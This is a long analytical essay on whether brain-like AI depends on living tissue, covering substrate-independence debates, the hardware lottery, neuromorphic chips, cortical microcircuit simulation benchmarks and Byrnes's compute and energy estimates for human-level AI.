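Cao also quotes an older paper by Chirimuuta that complicates the resource argument. Chirimuuta points out that living systems keep their functions steady through constant disturbance, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. A brain has to keep working while its molecules are replaced and some of its cells die. Evolution must therefore have used resources to make some details not matter, and a simpler description could omit those details. This makes it less likely that every property of the cell matters, but it doesn't guarantee that silicon could replace cells, since all the variation that brains tolerate is among living cells.

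### What energy and efficiency can prove

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, Thagard (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from energy alone. He argues that real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material. He admits that this isn't strictly deductive and concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases. He is right that the energy and time a system needs can determine whether it works at all. An animal that is too slow to recognise a predator doesn't survive, and a neural network built out of toilet paper would be useless. But two computers can play the same game of chess while using very different amounts of energy.

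Thagard cites a 2020 estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the day. That is about 25 million times what a brain uses, and Thagard compares it to the output of a nuclear power plant. That much electricity is very expensive, but companies can afford it. Chirimuuta herself mentions that operators are bringing nuclear reactors back into service to supply data centres.

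Neuromorphic machines need less power. By Thagard's figures, the brain has 86 billion neurons with roughly 10,000 connections each, or 860 trillion connections. A Hala Point machine has 128 billion connections and draws 2,600 watts, so about 6,700 of them would match the brain's total and draw 17 or 18 megawatts. Nobody has shown that so many machines would work well together, and linking them would take more power. Still, supplying the electricity for a spikes-only network of that size is feasible. If a human mind would take too much energy to run on silicon, the reason has to be the chemistry, which neither figure includes.

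Chirimuuta also draws on a 1989 paper by Michael Conrad, who compared brains with programmable computers. A programmable machine has to behave the same way whatever its physical quirks, because otherwise loading a new program would mean adjusting the hardware. Conrad held that this requirement prevents the machine from using much of what its material could do, whereas in a brain, structure and function change together. He thought it unreasonable to assume that this malleability doesn't matter for adaptive behaviour. His argument is a good reason to think that programmable machines waste resources, but it doesn't show that they can't reach the same behaviour by using more of them.

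She relies on the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar for the claim that analogue computing is more efficient than digital, but his conclusions are more mixed. In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar (1998) proposed that the most efficient computation combines the two, and that the brain probably does this. In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) analysed the resources that computation uses inside living cells and found that analogue methods have a large advantage only below a certain level of precision. Analogue signals accumulate noise from one stage to the next, while digital circuits clean up the signal at every stage.

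Cleaning up a signal deliberately discards physical detail. The brain seems to do something like this when it sends nearly uniform spikes. So even a designer trying to save resources would keep some physical details from affecting the computation. Chirimuuta grants that the need to control noise limits how far evolution could exploit its materials, but she doesn't say by how much.

Sarpeshkar's later paper poses a more direct problem for Chirimuuta. The equations for current in a transistor running at very low power closely resemble those for molecules in a chemical reaction. Researchers based gene circuits in *E. coli* bacteria on electronic circuits that exploit this physics. The bacteria could then perform operations resembling square roots with fewer than three genetic parts, while an earlier digital design made from DNA had needed 130. A design that exploited the physics of its material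 was therefore transferred between silicon and living cells, which Chirimuuta counts as fundamentally different. The circuits are tiny, so they tell us little about whether a brain's functions could be transferred in the same way, but they are a counterexample to the general rule that exploiting a material ties a function to it.

### Why silicon neuromorphic chips fall short too

If Chirimuuta is nevertheless right, neuromorphic chips are hardly any closer to a human mind than graphics processors are. She observes that the various neuromorphic chips are brain-like only if we equate neural processing with spikes and leave out chemical signalling. Most of them also use conventional silicon. An analogue chip such as BrainScaleS-2 does use the physics of its own circuits to compute, but those circuits are made of transistors rather than cells.

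Some laboratories have built artificial synapses from non-living organic membranes with structures like ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of a neuron. Chirimuuta doesn't expect this to be enough for a human-like mind. She thinks synthetic biology is the only feasible route, and that attempting it is currently unrealistic. Neuromorphic engineers could still learn from the brain how to build more efficient computers, as long as they pick principles that work in other materials.

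She writes that neuromorphic engineers have not yet explored living neural tissue, but the rack of cultured neurons in Singapore is at least a beginning. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional computing materials, lists living neurons alongside devices that compute with ions or DNA. The neurons have learned to play, for example, the video game Pong, but that is very far from human-like intelligence.

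People might expect the material view to imply that neuromorphic chips will give AI a human-like mind. It implies the opposite for every silicon chip now on sale. (The idea that living things have drives because they must keep themselves alive is a separate argument, and doesn't depend on what copying a brain would cost.)

### The reply from Piccinini and Drayson

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of physical computation, holds that all computation is medium independent, including the brain's. He and Neal Anderson reply that Chirimuuta has shown only that the brain's way of carrying out its computations depends on living cells, just as every physical computer's way depends on its own material. The same computation can still run in another material, as a sum can be done on paper or on a calculator. They point to convolutional networks, a design for image recognition that grew out of research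 on the visual cortex of cats and can now serve as a model of how brains recognise objects.

Zoe Drayson makes a similar objection, which Chirimuuta summarises. The properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information, but computing means implementing a formal system, and a formal system isn't tied to any physical property.

Chirimuuta answers that engineers invented digital computers to implement formal systems, whereas brains did not evolve for that purpose. Neuroscientists can model the brain by leaving things out, but that doesn't show that the brain implements a piece of mathematics. In *Two senses of medium independence*, Williams separates these two meanings of "abstract", leaving out detail and being mathematical, and asks philosophers to state which they intend. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), which argues that the brain does compute, uses the term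 "medium flexibility" instead of "medium independence" because the older term has caused confusion.

Chirimuuta adds that even if the brain implements a formal system, running that system on another material would be impractical if it required a data centre the size of Asia.

Much of this dispute is about what computation is, and Piccinini and Drayson could be entirely right about that without affecting her practical claim. But the practical claim needs numbers she doesn't have, though she says researchers could still estimate how much computing it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in a neural circuit. Until someone does, nobody can tell whether the obstacle is today's electricity supply or something closer to physical impossibility. Her conclusion that human-like AGI on digital hardware "is not feasible" is therefore stronger than her evidence.

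### Which functions would have to transfer?

Her second condition requires all of the brain's known cognitive capacities, so a machine that could plan, negotiate and do research would still fail if it lacked a human sense of smell. To assess safety, we need to know which capacities would be missing, and the argument doesn't show that.

Chirimuuta defines human-like AGI as having the whole integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, which is more than Byrnes requires. She says that artificial neural networks may develop, or already have, an "alien" form of information processing that we might want to call intelligence. Thagard likewise says that energy constraints don't make AI impossible, and that engineers might achieve it while ignoring how human minds work. Neither gives a reason to think powerful or dangerous AI needs living tissue.

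Proponents of this view could still be right about some of the functions that Byrnes wants to copy, most plausibly learning. Chirimuuta notes that changes in the brain's connections depend on chemical processes that current models leave out, and that these models learn at very different rates from animals. If the chemistry explains why animals can learn so much from a few examples, a brain-like learner may be harder to build than Byrnes expects.

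But a model can include the effects of brain chemistry without simulating every molecule. Suppose a transmitter spreads through a region and makes all the neurons there learn faster. A programmer might capture its effect with a single number, like the 0.5 in the household robot's learning rule, which sets how far each reward moves the old value. For some chemicals, one number would be far too crude. Experimenters can find out which ones by adding detail to a model and checking whether it learns better.

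The same goes for drives. Hunger involves a lot of body chemistry, but a battery gauge gives a robot rewarded for charging part of the same effect. This similarity doesn't show whether the robot would feel anything.

We don't yet know how sympathy works, and it may be one of the traits that need material like ours. If so, engineers could copy our ability to plan but not our concern for other people.

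## The view that hardware steers which algorithms are found and used

Byrnes and Chirimuuta disagree about whether an algorithm from the brain can run on a different material. The steering view instead concerns which algorithms researchers choose, and it assumes that they mostly pursue those they have the resources to test.

If this view is right, neuromorphic chips could affect safety indirectly. They would make certain algorithms more efficient to run, research on those algorithms would grow, and the resulting AI systems would have different properties from today's, though each of these steps could fail to happen.

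### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An early example of an idea held back by hardware is the analytical engine, Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a programmable mechanical computer. Babbage never built it, partly because he struggled to make parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas a century later, when they had electronics that could implement them.

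Neural networks also had to wait for suitable hardware. By 1989 researchers had most of the methods behind deep learning, including backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. But the field didn't widely accept deep networks as promising until about three decades later. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need, because all the data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s ran logic programs, which suited the rule-based AI of the time.

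GPUs came from the video game industry, and in the 2000s researchers found that they were also good at multiplying matrices. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another paper reported doing the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

*The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the strengths and limits of hardware have shaped modern AI more than neuroscience has. It gives the example of chess, where IBM's Deep Blue ran on custom chips and used an algorithm that suited them but wasn't particularly brain-like.

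This history is suggestive, but Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The best-known cases are also ideas that eventually did well, and people easily forget ideas that would have failed on any hardware. Research on neural networks continued for decades without suitable chips. So the evidence that hardware delays ideas is better than the evidence that it determines which ones eventually succeed. A delay could still matter for safety, because it affects which kind of AI becomes powerful first.

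Some writers think the same thing is happening now. Hooker cites a 2019 paper about capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives. Seol's *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) goes further, arguing that transformers became the default because GPUs made them convenient. Seol wants AI to have differently structured modules for different tasks, as the brain does. Nobody has shown that such a system would work better, though the hardware lottery would make any advantage harder to demonstrate.

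### What each kind of chip makes cheap

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, survey neural networks and compare what the two kinds of hardware handle naturally. The main contrasts are these:

| | Graphics processors | Neuromorphic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Dense matrix multiplication | Sparse, irregular events |
| Timing | Large batches of inputs, in lockstep | Each unit responds when a spike arrives |
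| Memory | Weights travel from separate memory | Weights and each unit's state stay beside the circuits |
| Learning | Backpropagation, before use | Local rules, which can run during use |

Backpropagation fits GPUs well. It stores the output of every unit during the forward pass, then runs a synchronised backward pass that consists largely of more matrix multiplication. Al Mubasher and Awad think this fit is part of the reason backpropagation dominates.

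Batching is another advantage of GPUs, and it has a less obvious consequence. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, gives a simple formula for the energy a language model uses per token (a word or part of a word):

energy per token = (m × b + k) / b

where b is the number of requests that the GPU handles together, k the energy needed to load the weights, and m the extra energy for each request. Suppose k is 100 units and m is 1. A single user then costs 101 units per token, but a hundred users together cost only 2 units each.

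The saving depends on those users sharing the same weights. If a model learned continually from each person, the GPU would have to load different weights for each user, unless the personal changes were small enough to store separately. GPUs are therefore better suited to a single frozen model that serves many people. A neuromorphic chip keeps its weights in place, so giving each user a continually learning model would reduce efficiency less.

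Learning rules on such chips are usually local, like those of early spiking networks. The simplest use only the activity on either side of a connection. Loihi 2 and the Chinese chip Darwin3 also support three-factor rules, which add another signal, such as a reward. The connection keeps a brief trace of recent activity on both sides, and its strength changes if a reward arrives before the trace fades.

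But the operations that run efficiently differ between neuromorphic designs. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) notes that the field has no universally accepted model of computation, and that designers exploit many different physical effects. For example, the Peking University chip that merges memory and computation runs neural networks combined with differential equations, according to Xinhua's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026). The electrical conductance of its memory cells drifts over time. Engineers normally treat such drift as a defect, but in this chip it is predictable enough to do part of the calculation.

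The team reports that the chip reconstructed the folded surface of the cortex up to 478 times faster than a GPU. Chik identifies the GPU as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. This is evidence that new hardware can make a very different kind of computation fast, but not that the hardware favours brain-like AI, because the chip was modelling the shape of a brain rather than how a brain thinks.

Laydevant and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. Silicon and living tissue have different physics, so the algorithms that best suit a silicon chip may not be the brain's. They admire the silicon retina that Mead and his colleagues built, because transistors naturally reproduce the retina's logarithmic response to light. But they think engineers have too often forced electronics to imitate idealised neurons, which makes the hardware less efficient. They would prefer engineers to ask what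 would have evolved if biology had had the chip's physics. Engineers who took this advice might build neuromorphic chips that work better but resemble the brain less.

### The missing learning rule

Even if a chip makes a brain-like algorithm efficient to run, researchers won't use the algorithm much unless it works. The hardest problem is credit assignment, which means working out which of a network's connections to change after a mistake. Backpropagation solves this by sending detailed error information to every layer, but local rules don't have that information.

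Al Mubasher and Awad find that no alternative yet rivals backpropagation in deep networks. They classify 32 combinations of network design and learning method. Sixteen use backpropagation or a close relative to calculate exact gradients, and seven more use approximate or indirect gradients. The more biologically realistic methods all lose some scale, depth or generality. They say they would change their conclusion if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet image collection, or on a GPT-class language model, with comparable computing power for training.

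Until then, neuromorphic chips use less energy to run a network but don't provide a way to train a large one. Engineers usually train large spiking networks on GPUs and then transfer them to the chip. The chip may somewhat influence the network's design, but GPUs must also be able to train the network.

The chips can still be useful for research. Intel's original Loihi beat conventional solvers by more than a factor of 1,000 on a combined measure of energy and delay for one kind of sparse coding problem, which involves explaining a signal with as few components as possible. Advantages of this size could attract researchers to particular problems, but they are a weaker reason to expect a new route to general intelligence.

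### Do chips lead research or follow it?

Critics of the steering view can reply that research hardware mostly follows algorithms that have already succeeded. Hooker's own figures support this reply. In 2020 a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and made economic sense only if people would use it for more than three years. Designers therefore prefer to optimise for models that already have customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also direct hardware design by writing algorithms for machines that don't yet exist, which creates a market for those machines.

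Public support for neuromorphic research is small by comparison. The University of Texas at San Antonio describes a $4 million federal grant for THOR, a network that gives researchers access to neuromorphic hardware. Developing one commercial chip costs far more.

Much of the recent evidence favours the critics. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A highly energy-efficient multi-core neuromorphic architecture for training deep spiking neural networks*, say that local rules can train only shallow networks, so they built backpropagation into the hardware. Each core has separate circuits for running the network forwards, sending errors backwards and calculating the weight changes. The team demonstrated the design on reconfigurable chips. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, used a gradient-based method to train spiking networks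 even for BrainScaleS-2, the analogue chip that comes closest to biology.

New chips also have to run the models people already use. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), for example, compares eight AI accelerators by how well they run language models. Such a test would not show whether a chip was excellent for some untried kind of AI.

Neuromorphic engineers are now adapting their own chips to language models. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimated that a model with 370 million parameters would generate text on Loihi 2 almost three times as fast as similar-sized transformers on a small Nvidia GPU, with about half the energy per token. But one of those transformers averaged 51 percent on a set of language tests, compared with about 40 percent for the model on Loihi 2.

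The team chose a recurrent model instead of an ordinary transformer, which is some evidence for steering. The model carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, and its weights are limited to three values so that the chip can add instead of multiplying. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) then trained the model further to set small signals to exactly zero, so that the chip could skip them. This removed up to 76 percent of the arithmetic, with a small loss of accuracy. They project that the speed on Loihi 2 would rise from 41.5 tokens per second to about 224, but they haven't yet measured it.

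So the hardware affected which algorithm the engineers used, but only within limits. Although the model is sparser and more recurrent than a transformer, it still learns to predict text by backpropagation, and the chip did not lead the engineers to give the model hunger or curiosity.

The commercial incentive to switch chips may also be weaker than it looks. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person speaking 200 words a minute uses about 6 joules of brain energy per word, and finds that language models on current GPUs generally use less. The comparison is rough, since the brain does many other things during speech and the GPU figures depend on batching. But it makes the brain's 20 watts a less impressive benchmark for a data centre, where a chip can process requests from a hundred users together, than for a robot or a phone that serves one.

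Researchers sometimes develop brain-inspired algorithms before suitable chips are available. On a forum for the Thousand Brains Project, which develops Hawkins's theory of the neocortex, a contributor to the thread *David Eagleman Podcast with Jeff Hawkins* explains that the project's software uses only a tiny subset of its weights for each input. GPUs are poorly suited to this, so the team runs the software on ordinary processors while looking for partners who make specialised hardware. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a network that relies on local computation, partly as a bet on future chips, but its training method still runs efficiently on GPUs. Better chips might still determine whether such projects stay small.

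The critics' reply is strongest while neuromorphic chips are scarce, but that may change. Muir and Sheik (2025), in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, expect widespread commercial adoption after several false starts. GPUs became available to AI researchers because people wanted better video games. If manufacturers put neuromorphic chips into millions of cameras and hearing aids, researchers could likewise get cheap hardware that was made for other purposes.

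### How the resulting systems might differ

If neuromorphic chips became common, the property they would most likely affect is whether AI systems keep learning in use. Fellous and colleagues contrast today's frozen language models with animals, which learn over seconds, hours and years. The workshop's participants want AI that can learn throughout its lifetime. Chips with local learning would make this easier, so systems that change after testing would become more common.

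The missing learning rule is an obstacle here too. Fellous and colleagues say that attempts to make language models learn continually have damaged what the models had already learned. If local rules remain limited to shallow networks, the first systems to learn on such chips will probably be small, such as a sensor that adapts to its surroundings. Such systems raise fewer safety concerns than a general-purpose agent would.

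The link to drives is weaker. Three-factor rules let a system learn from reward while it runs, using few resources. Such a system is closer to the AI that worries Byrnes than to a chatbot trained mostly on human text. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* notes that researchers have used SpiNNaker2 to demonstrate reward-based learning. But these rules work the same whether the reward comes from an owner's approval or a charged battery. Cheap chips could therefore lead to more reward-driven AI without making its motives any more human. Developers can also build reward-driven AI without neuromorphic chips, as DeepMind did with MuZero.

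Hardware might also influence which algorithms are found and used by bringing certain researchers together. The workshop that Fellous and colleagues describe included both chip designers and researchers who want to give AI artificial emotions. Funding for neuromorphic chips could help such groups grow, and some of their members might then copy the brain's systems of motivation. This seems plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and funding for brain-inspired software could do the same.

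## Whether the same brain-like network runs on ordinary chips

The household robots kept their drives when their network moved to a graphics processor, but only if the network still computed the same thing there. Engineers have spent years testing how well spiking neural networks meet that condition.

People who claim that a brain-like network could run on ordinary chips may mean that the chips can compute the same function, that they can do so at a usable speed, or that they can do so at an affordable price. A system's motives depend on the function it computes, while speed and price determine who can run it and for what. A mind running twenty times slower than a person could have the same motives as a fast one, but it would be too slow to drive a car.

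### A square millimetre of cortex

The best evidence comes from a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the network beneath one square millimetre of the cortex's surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million connections, an average of about 3,880 onto each neuron. The neurons lie in four layers, each with some cells that excite others and some that inhibit them. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit like the one in the worked example.

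Earlier modellers had used fewer connections than real cortex has, and couldn't be sure how much this changed the activity. The 2014 model removed that doubt, but a computer at first needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this slowness set off a competition among simulator builders, and how the model became their standard benchmark.

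Researchers compare machines on two numbers. The real-time factor is the time a simulation takes divided by the time it simulates. A factor of 20 means one second of brain activity takes 20 seconds to simulate, and anything below 1 is faster than real time. The other is energy per synaptic event, where a synaptic event is the delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron. Ten simulated seconds of the microcircuit contain about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events.

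### Does the copy behave like the original?

Two correct simulations of this network won't usually agree spike for spike. One chip may round a number slightly differently from another, so a neuron fires a fraction of a millisecond later, and the difference then spreads. Researchers therefore compare how often the neurons in each group fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, and how strongly neurons' activity is correlated. The reference is usually a run of NEST, a long-established simulator for ordinary processors.

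The network has met this standard on server processors, graphics cards, reconfigurable chips and SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker2. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) found that it still passed after they halved the number of bits in each connection strength.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds, though, because Senk and colleagues point out that the correlation measures stay the same even if every connection strength within a group is replaced by the group's average. A trained network stores what it learned in the individual strengths, so a test that can't detect their loss tells us little about whether a skill or a goal would survive. The microcircuit, which just receives background input and fires, has no skills or goals anyway.

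For trained networks, the more relevant evidence is that developers usually train them on graphics processors and then transfer them to neuromorphic chips, which would be pointless if the transfer didn't preserve their function. Digital neuromorphic chips can preserve it because, like graphics processors, they do arithmetic on stored numbers and can load the same weights.

### Speed and energy

These are the main results for the full-size microcircuit. Senk and colleagues collected the figures up to 2023, and Schöfmann and colleagues added the last one in October 2026.

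| Hardware | Year | Real-time factor | Microjoules per synaptic event | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, first attempt | 2018 | 20 | 4.4 | Whole system |
| SpiNNaker, improved software | 2019 | 1 | 0.60 | Whole system |
| Two servers with ordinary processors | 2022 | 0.53 | 0.48 | Servers |
| One RTX 4090 graphics card | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 | Workstation (estimate) |
| Cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 | Circuit boards |
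| Four Graphcore processors | 2026 | 0.044 | 0.013 | Processors only |

SpiNNaker was designed to simulate spiking networks in real time, but its first result fell short of that goal. In the same year, a team at the University of Sussex ran the microcircuit on a single graphics card. Vowles (2018) reports in *Computer hardware originally designed for 3D games could hold the key* that the card was faster than both SpiNNaker and a supercomputer and used about a tenth of the energy.

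A year later, SpiNNaker was twenty times faster with the same type of chip. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, explain why it had been slow. Each core had to update its neurons and also process every spike that reached them, and some cores received more than 300 extra spike packets in a single 0.1-millisecond step. The starting conditions also made over 4,000 neurons fire in the first step. The Manchester team divided the work among different cores and chose starting conditions that caused less initial firing. These figures therefore depend on the programming as well as the chip, so an early bad result is weak evidence against any machine.

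The chips also come from different generations. SpiNNaker uses a 130-nanometre manufacturing process and the RTX 4090 a 5-nanometre one, which packs far more transistors into the same area. Senk and colleagues find that on conventional processors and graphics cards, halving the process size makes the simulation roughly four times faster. SpiNNaker keeps up with ordinary chips whose process is ten times finer, so a modern version of its design should do considerably better than the SpiNNaker result in the table.

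The energy figures also don't all cover the same equipment. SpiNNaker's includes power supplies, a network switch and cooling fans, while Graphcore's covers only the processors. The Graphcore system's reported energy use is 3.6 times lower than the reconfigurable cluster's, but the cluster's figure includes external memory and other board components. Schöfmann and colleagues themselves warn about this.

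Neuromorphic design can still be useful, despite the results in the table. Graphcore made its processors for machine learning, with no special circuits for spikes, but each of their 1,472 cores has its own fast memory, as on a neuromorphic chip. Schöfmann and colleagues credit this memory for the record. They also found that spreading the network over eight processors instead of four slowed the simulation, because the spikes had further to travel. For this job, at least, keeping memory close to computation seems to matter more than building neurons in silicon.

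Graphics cards have a different limit, the time it takes to start jobs. A program must start several small jobs on the card in every step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. With four starts per step, the program spends at least 10 microseconds starting jobs for every 100 microseconds it simulates, so it can't run much more than ten times faster than real time, however powerful the card is.

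For a small network, this overhead can outweigh everything else. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a SpiNNaker2 chip took 5 to 12 microseconds per step, while a consumer graphics card took 2.4 milliseconds. But setting up the SpiNNaker2 system used ten to a hundred times more energy than setting up the ordinary computers, so it would save energy overall only over a long run.

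A robot also needs every step of a simulation to finish on time. Rhodes and colleagues distinguish this from taking ten seconds overall to simulate ten seconds, and the 2019 SpiNNaker run met the stricter standard for twelve hours at a stretch. A machine that falls behind during bursts of activity and catches up later would give the same result in a study of the cortex, but it might make a robot react too late. A slow chip can change behaviour in that situation because the robot's surroundings keep changing while the chip computes.

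### Networks that don't fit

Brain-like networks often don't fit on brain-like chips. Intel's original Loihi and IBM's older TrueNorth chip both restrict the precision of connection strengths, the delays between neurons and the kinds of neuron they can run. BrainScaleS-2, the analogue chip, provides 256 synapses per neuron circuit, but an average neuron in the microcircuit needs 3,880. Each chip has 131,072 synapses in all, so Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips.

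Its predecessor, BrainScaleS-1, fills an entire silicon wafer, runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, and uses at most 0.012 microjoules per synaptic event. That would be by far the best speed in the table, but the wafer has only 43 million synapses and the microcircuit needs 300 million, so researchers had to shrink the network. They also replaced its synapse model with one that the circuits could implement, so moving to the more lifelike hardware changed the network more than moving to a graphics card did.

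When a network suits the chip, the energy savings can be large. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, a 2026 paper on simulating a tiny worm's nervous system, reports that Loihi 2 used far less energy than a conventional simulator at all three network sizes tested. It also suggests that storing and routing connections may limit larger simulations more than the number of neurons does.

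### From a square millimetre to a whole brain

Conventional computers have simulated networks with as many neurons as the human brain, about a million times the number in the microcircuit. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion connections on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with ordinary Arm processor cores. They also cite an earlier simulation with as many neurons and about half as many connections, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors.

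These networks have a human brain's size and rough layout, but no person's memories or abilities. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons each region should have and how likely regions were to be connected, then drew the connection strengths at random. Because the connections are random, the program can save memory by regenerating each one from the same seed whenever a spike arrives, instead of storing it. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 percent of the original. Regeneration no longer works once a network has learned, because its connection strengths then depend on its history and have to be stored.

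Neither the microcircuit benchmark nor CerebroSim includes plasticity, the changes in connections through which brains learn. Feng and colleagues left it out because neuroscientists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain. Simulating plasticity would also take a lot of computation, and Senk and colleagues say that even the best simulators can't yet handle it in networks larger than the microcircuit. Ordinary chips can run small networks that learn, and the Sussex team tested one on graphics cards, but learning may take days of simulated time. At Graphcore's speed, simulating a day of microcircuit activity takes about an hour.

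More realistic neurons also take more computation. In 2025, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran a simulation of the mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC, 2025). CerebroSim has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses, yet by Feng and colleagues' figures it sustained only about three times as many arithmetic operations per second. The Fugaku simulation's neurons were far more detailed than leaky integrate-and-fire units, but they still didn't reproduce all the chemistry that Chirimuuta and Cao consider important.

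The claim about function is therefore secure for networks of simple spiking neurons and still open for brains.

### Byrnes's estimate

Byrnes thinks human-level AI will need much less computing power than these simulations suggest. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 percent chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people will have known how to build such an AI for about three years by then.

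Byrnes starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith on the brain's computing power. He assumes the brain has 100 trillion synapses, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion synaptic events per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per event. Byrnes thinks 1 is enough, partly because of a model in which the branches of a cortical neuron do little more than simple logic. So 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second should suffice, and an RTX 4090 can do about 83 trillion.

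He considers even this a very conservative upper bound, because it still counts the brain's events one by one. Someone who understood the learning algorithm could write it directly for the chip. He guesses that this would save a further factor of 100, but acknowledges that he offers no justification for that number.

He uses a pocket calculator as a comparison. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps. It can also simulate every transistor in a calculator while the calculator multiplies them, which gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude longer. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock speed a thousand times that of the console. Imperfect imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz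 PCs in the 1990s.

In that example, the imperfect versions generally needed patches for particular games because some of the omitted details mattered. Programmers could find those details by playing the games and seeing what broke. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a simplified cortex has lost something important, and a change in what it finds rewarding might take longer to notice than a change in how well it plays chess. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use brute force instead.

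### The power bill

The benchmark makes it possible to price the approach that Byrnes thinks people should avoid. Suppose somebody simulated a whole brain neuron by neuron on RTX 4090 cards, at the 0.074 microjoules per synaptic event measured for the microcircuit:

10 trillion events per second × 0.074 microjoules = 0.74 megawatts

100 trillion events per second × 0.074 microjoules = 7.4 megawatts

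That is between 37,000 and 370,000 times the brain's 20 watts, but still a small fraction of the half gigawatt that Thagard cites.

The real figure would probably be higher. Linking thousands of cards takes energy, and the microcircuit's neurons fire about 3.2 times per second, more often than Byrnes assumes for the brain as a whole. A simulator has to update neurons even while they are silent, so a quieter network uses more energy per event. Better chips would lower the figure. At Graphcore's 0.013 microjoules per event, the range falls to between 0.13 and 1.3 megawatts, counting only the processors.

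Byrnes thinks a chip could use far more power than a brain and still be practical. If it needed 1,000 times as much, it would draw 20 kilowatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost $2 an hour. That is less than the minimum wage where he lives, so he thinks hardly anyone would care.

At the same price, the neuron-by-neuron simulation would cost between $74 and $740 an hour in electricity alone. A laboratory could pay that for an experiment, but few employers would pay it for an ordinary worker. If Byrnes is right that a direct implementation saves a factor of 100, the bill drops to between 74 cents and $7.40 an hour. His lack of concern about energy therefore depends a good deal on that factor of 100, which he didn't justify.

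### Memory and Jacob Cannell's objection

A processor also has to store the AI's knowledge and fetch it quickly. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, far less than its 100 trillion synapses might suggest. He reasoned that perhaps a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model. He also thought that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and contained about a hundred times as much of this knowledge as any person has. These figures imply about 1 gigabyte for that tenth of the cortex, and 10 gigabytes for all of it.

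A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, including telephone directories. In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes. He conceded that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely guesses in case one turns out to be right. He kept his headline probabilities, saying he had already left room for such errors.

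The correction from 10 to 100 gigabytes matters because an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so only the smaller amount would fit. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through everything the AI knew 100 times a second under the old estimate, but only 10 times under the new one, even if the data fitted. Byrnes can reply that people don't search their whole memory for every thought, which is why they sometimes need a reminder to recall something they know.

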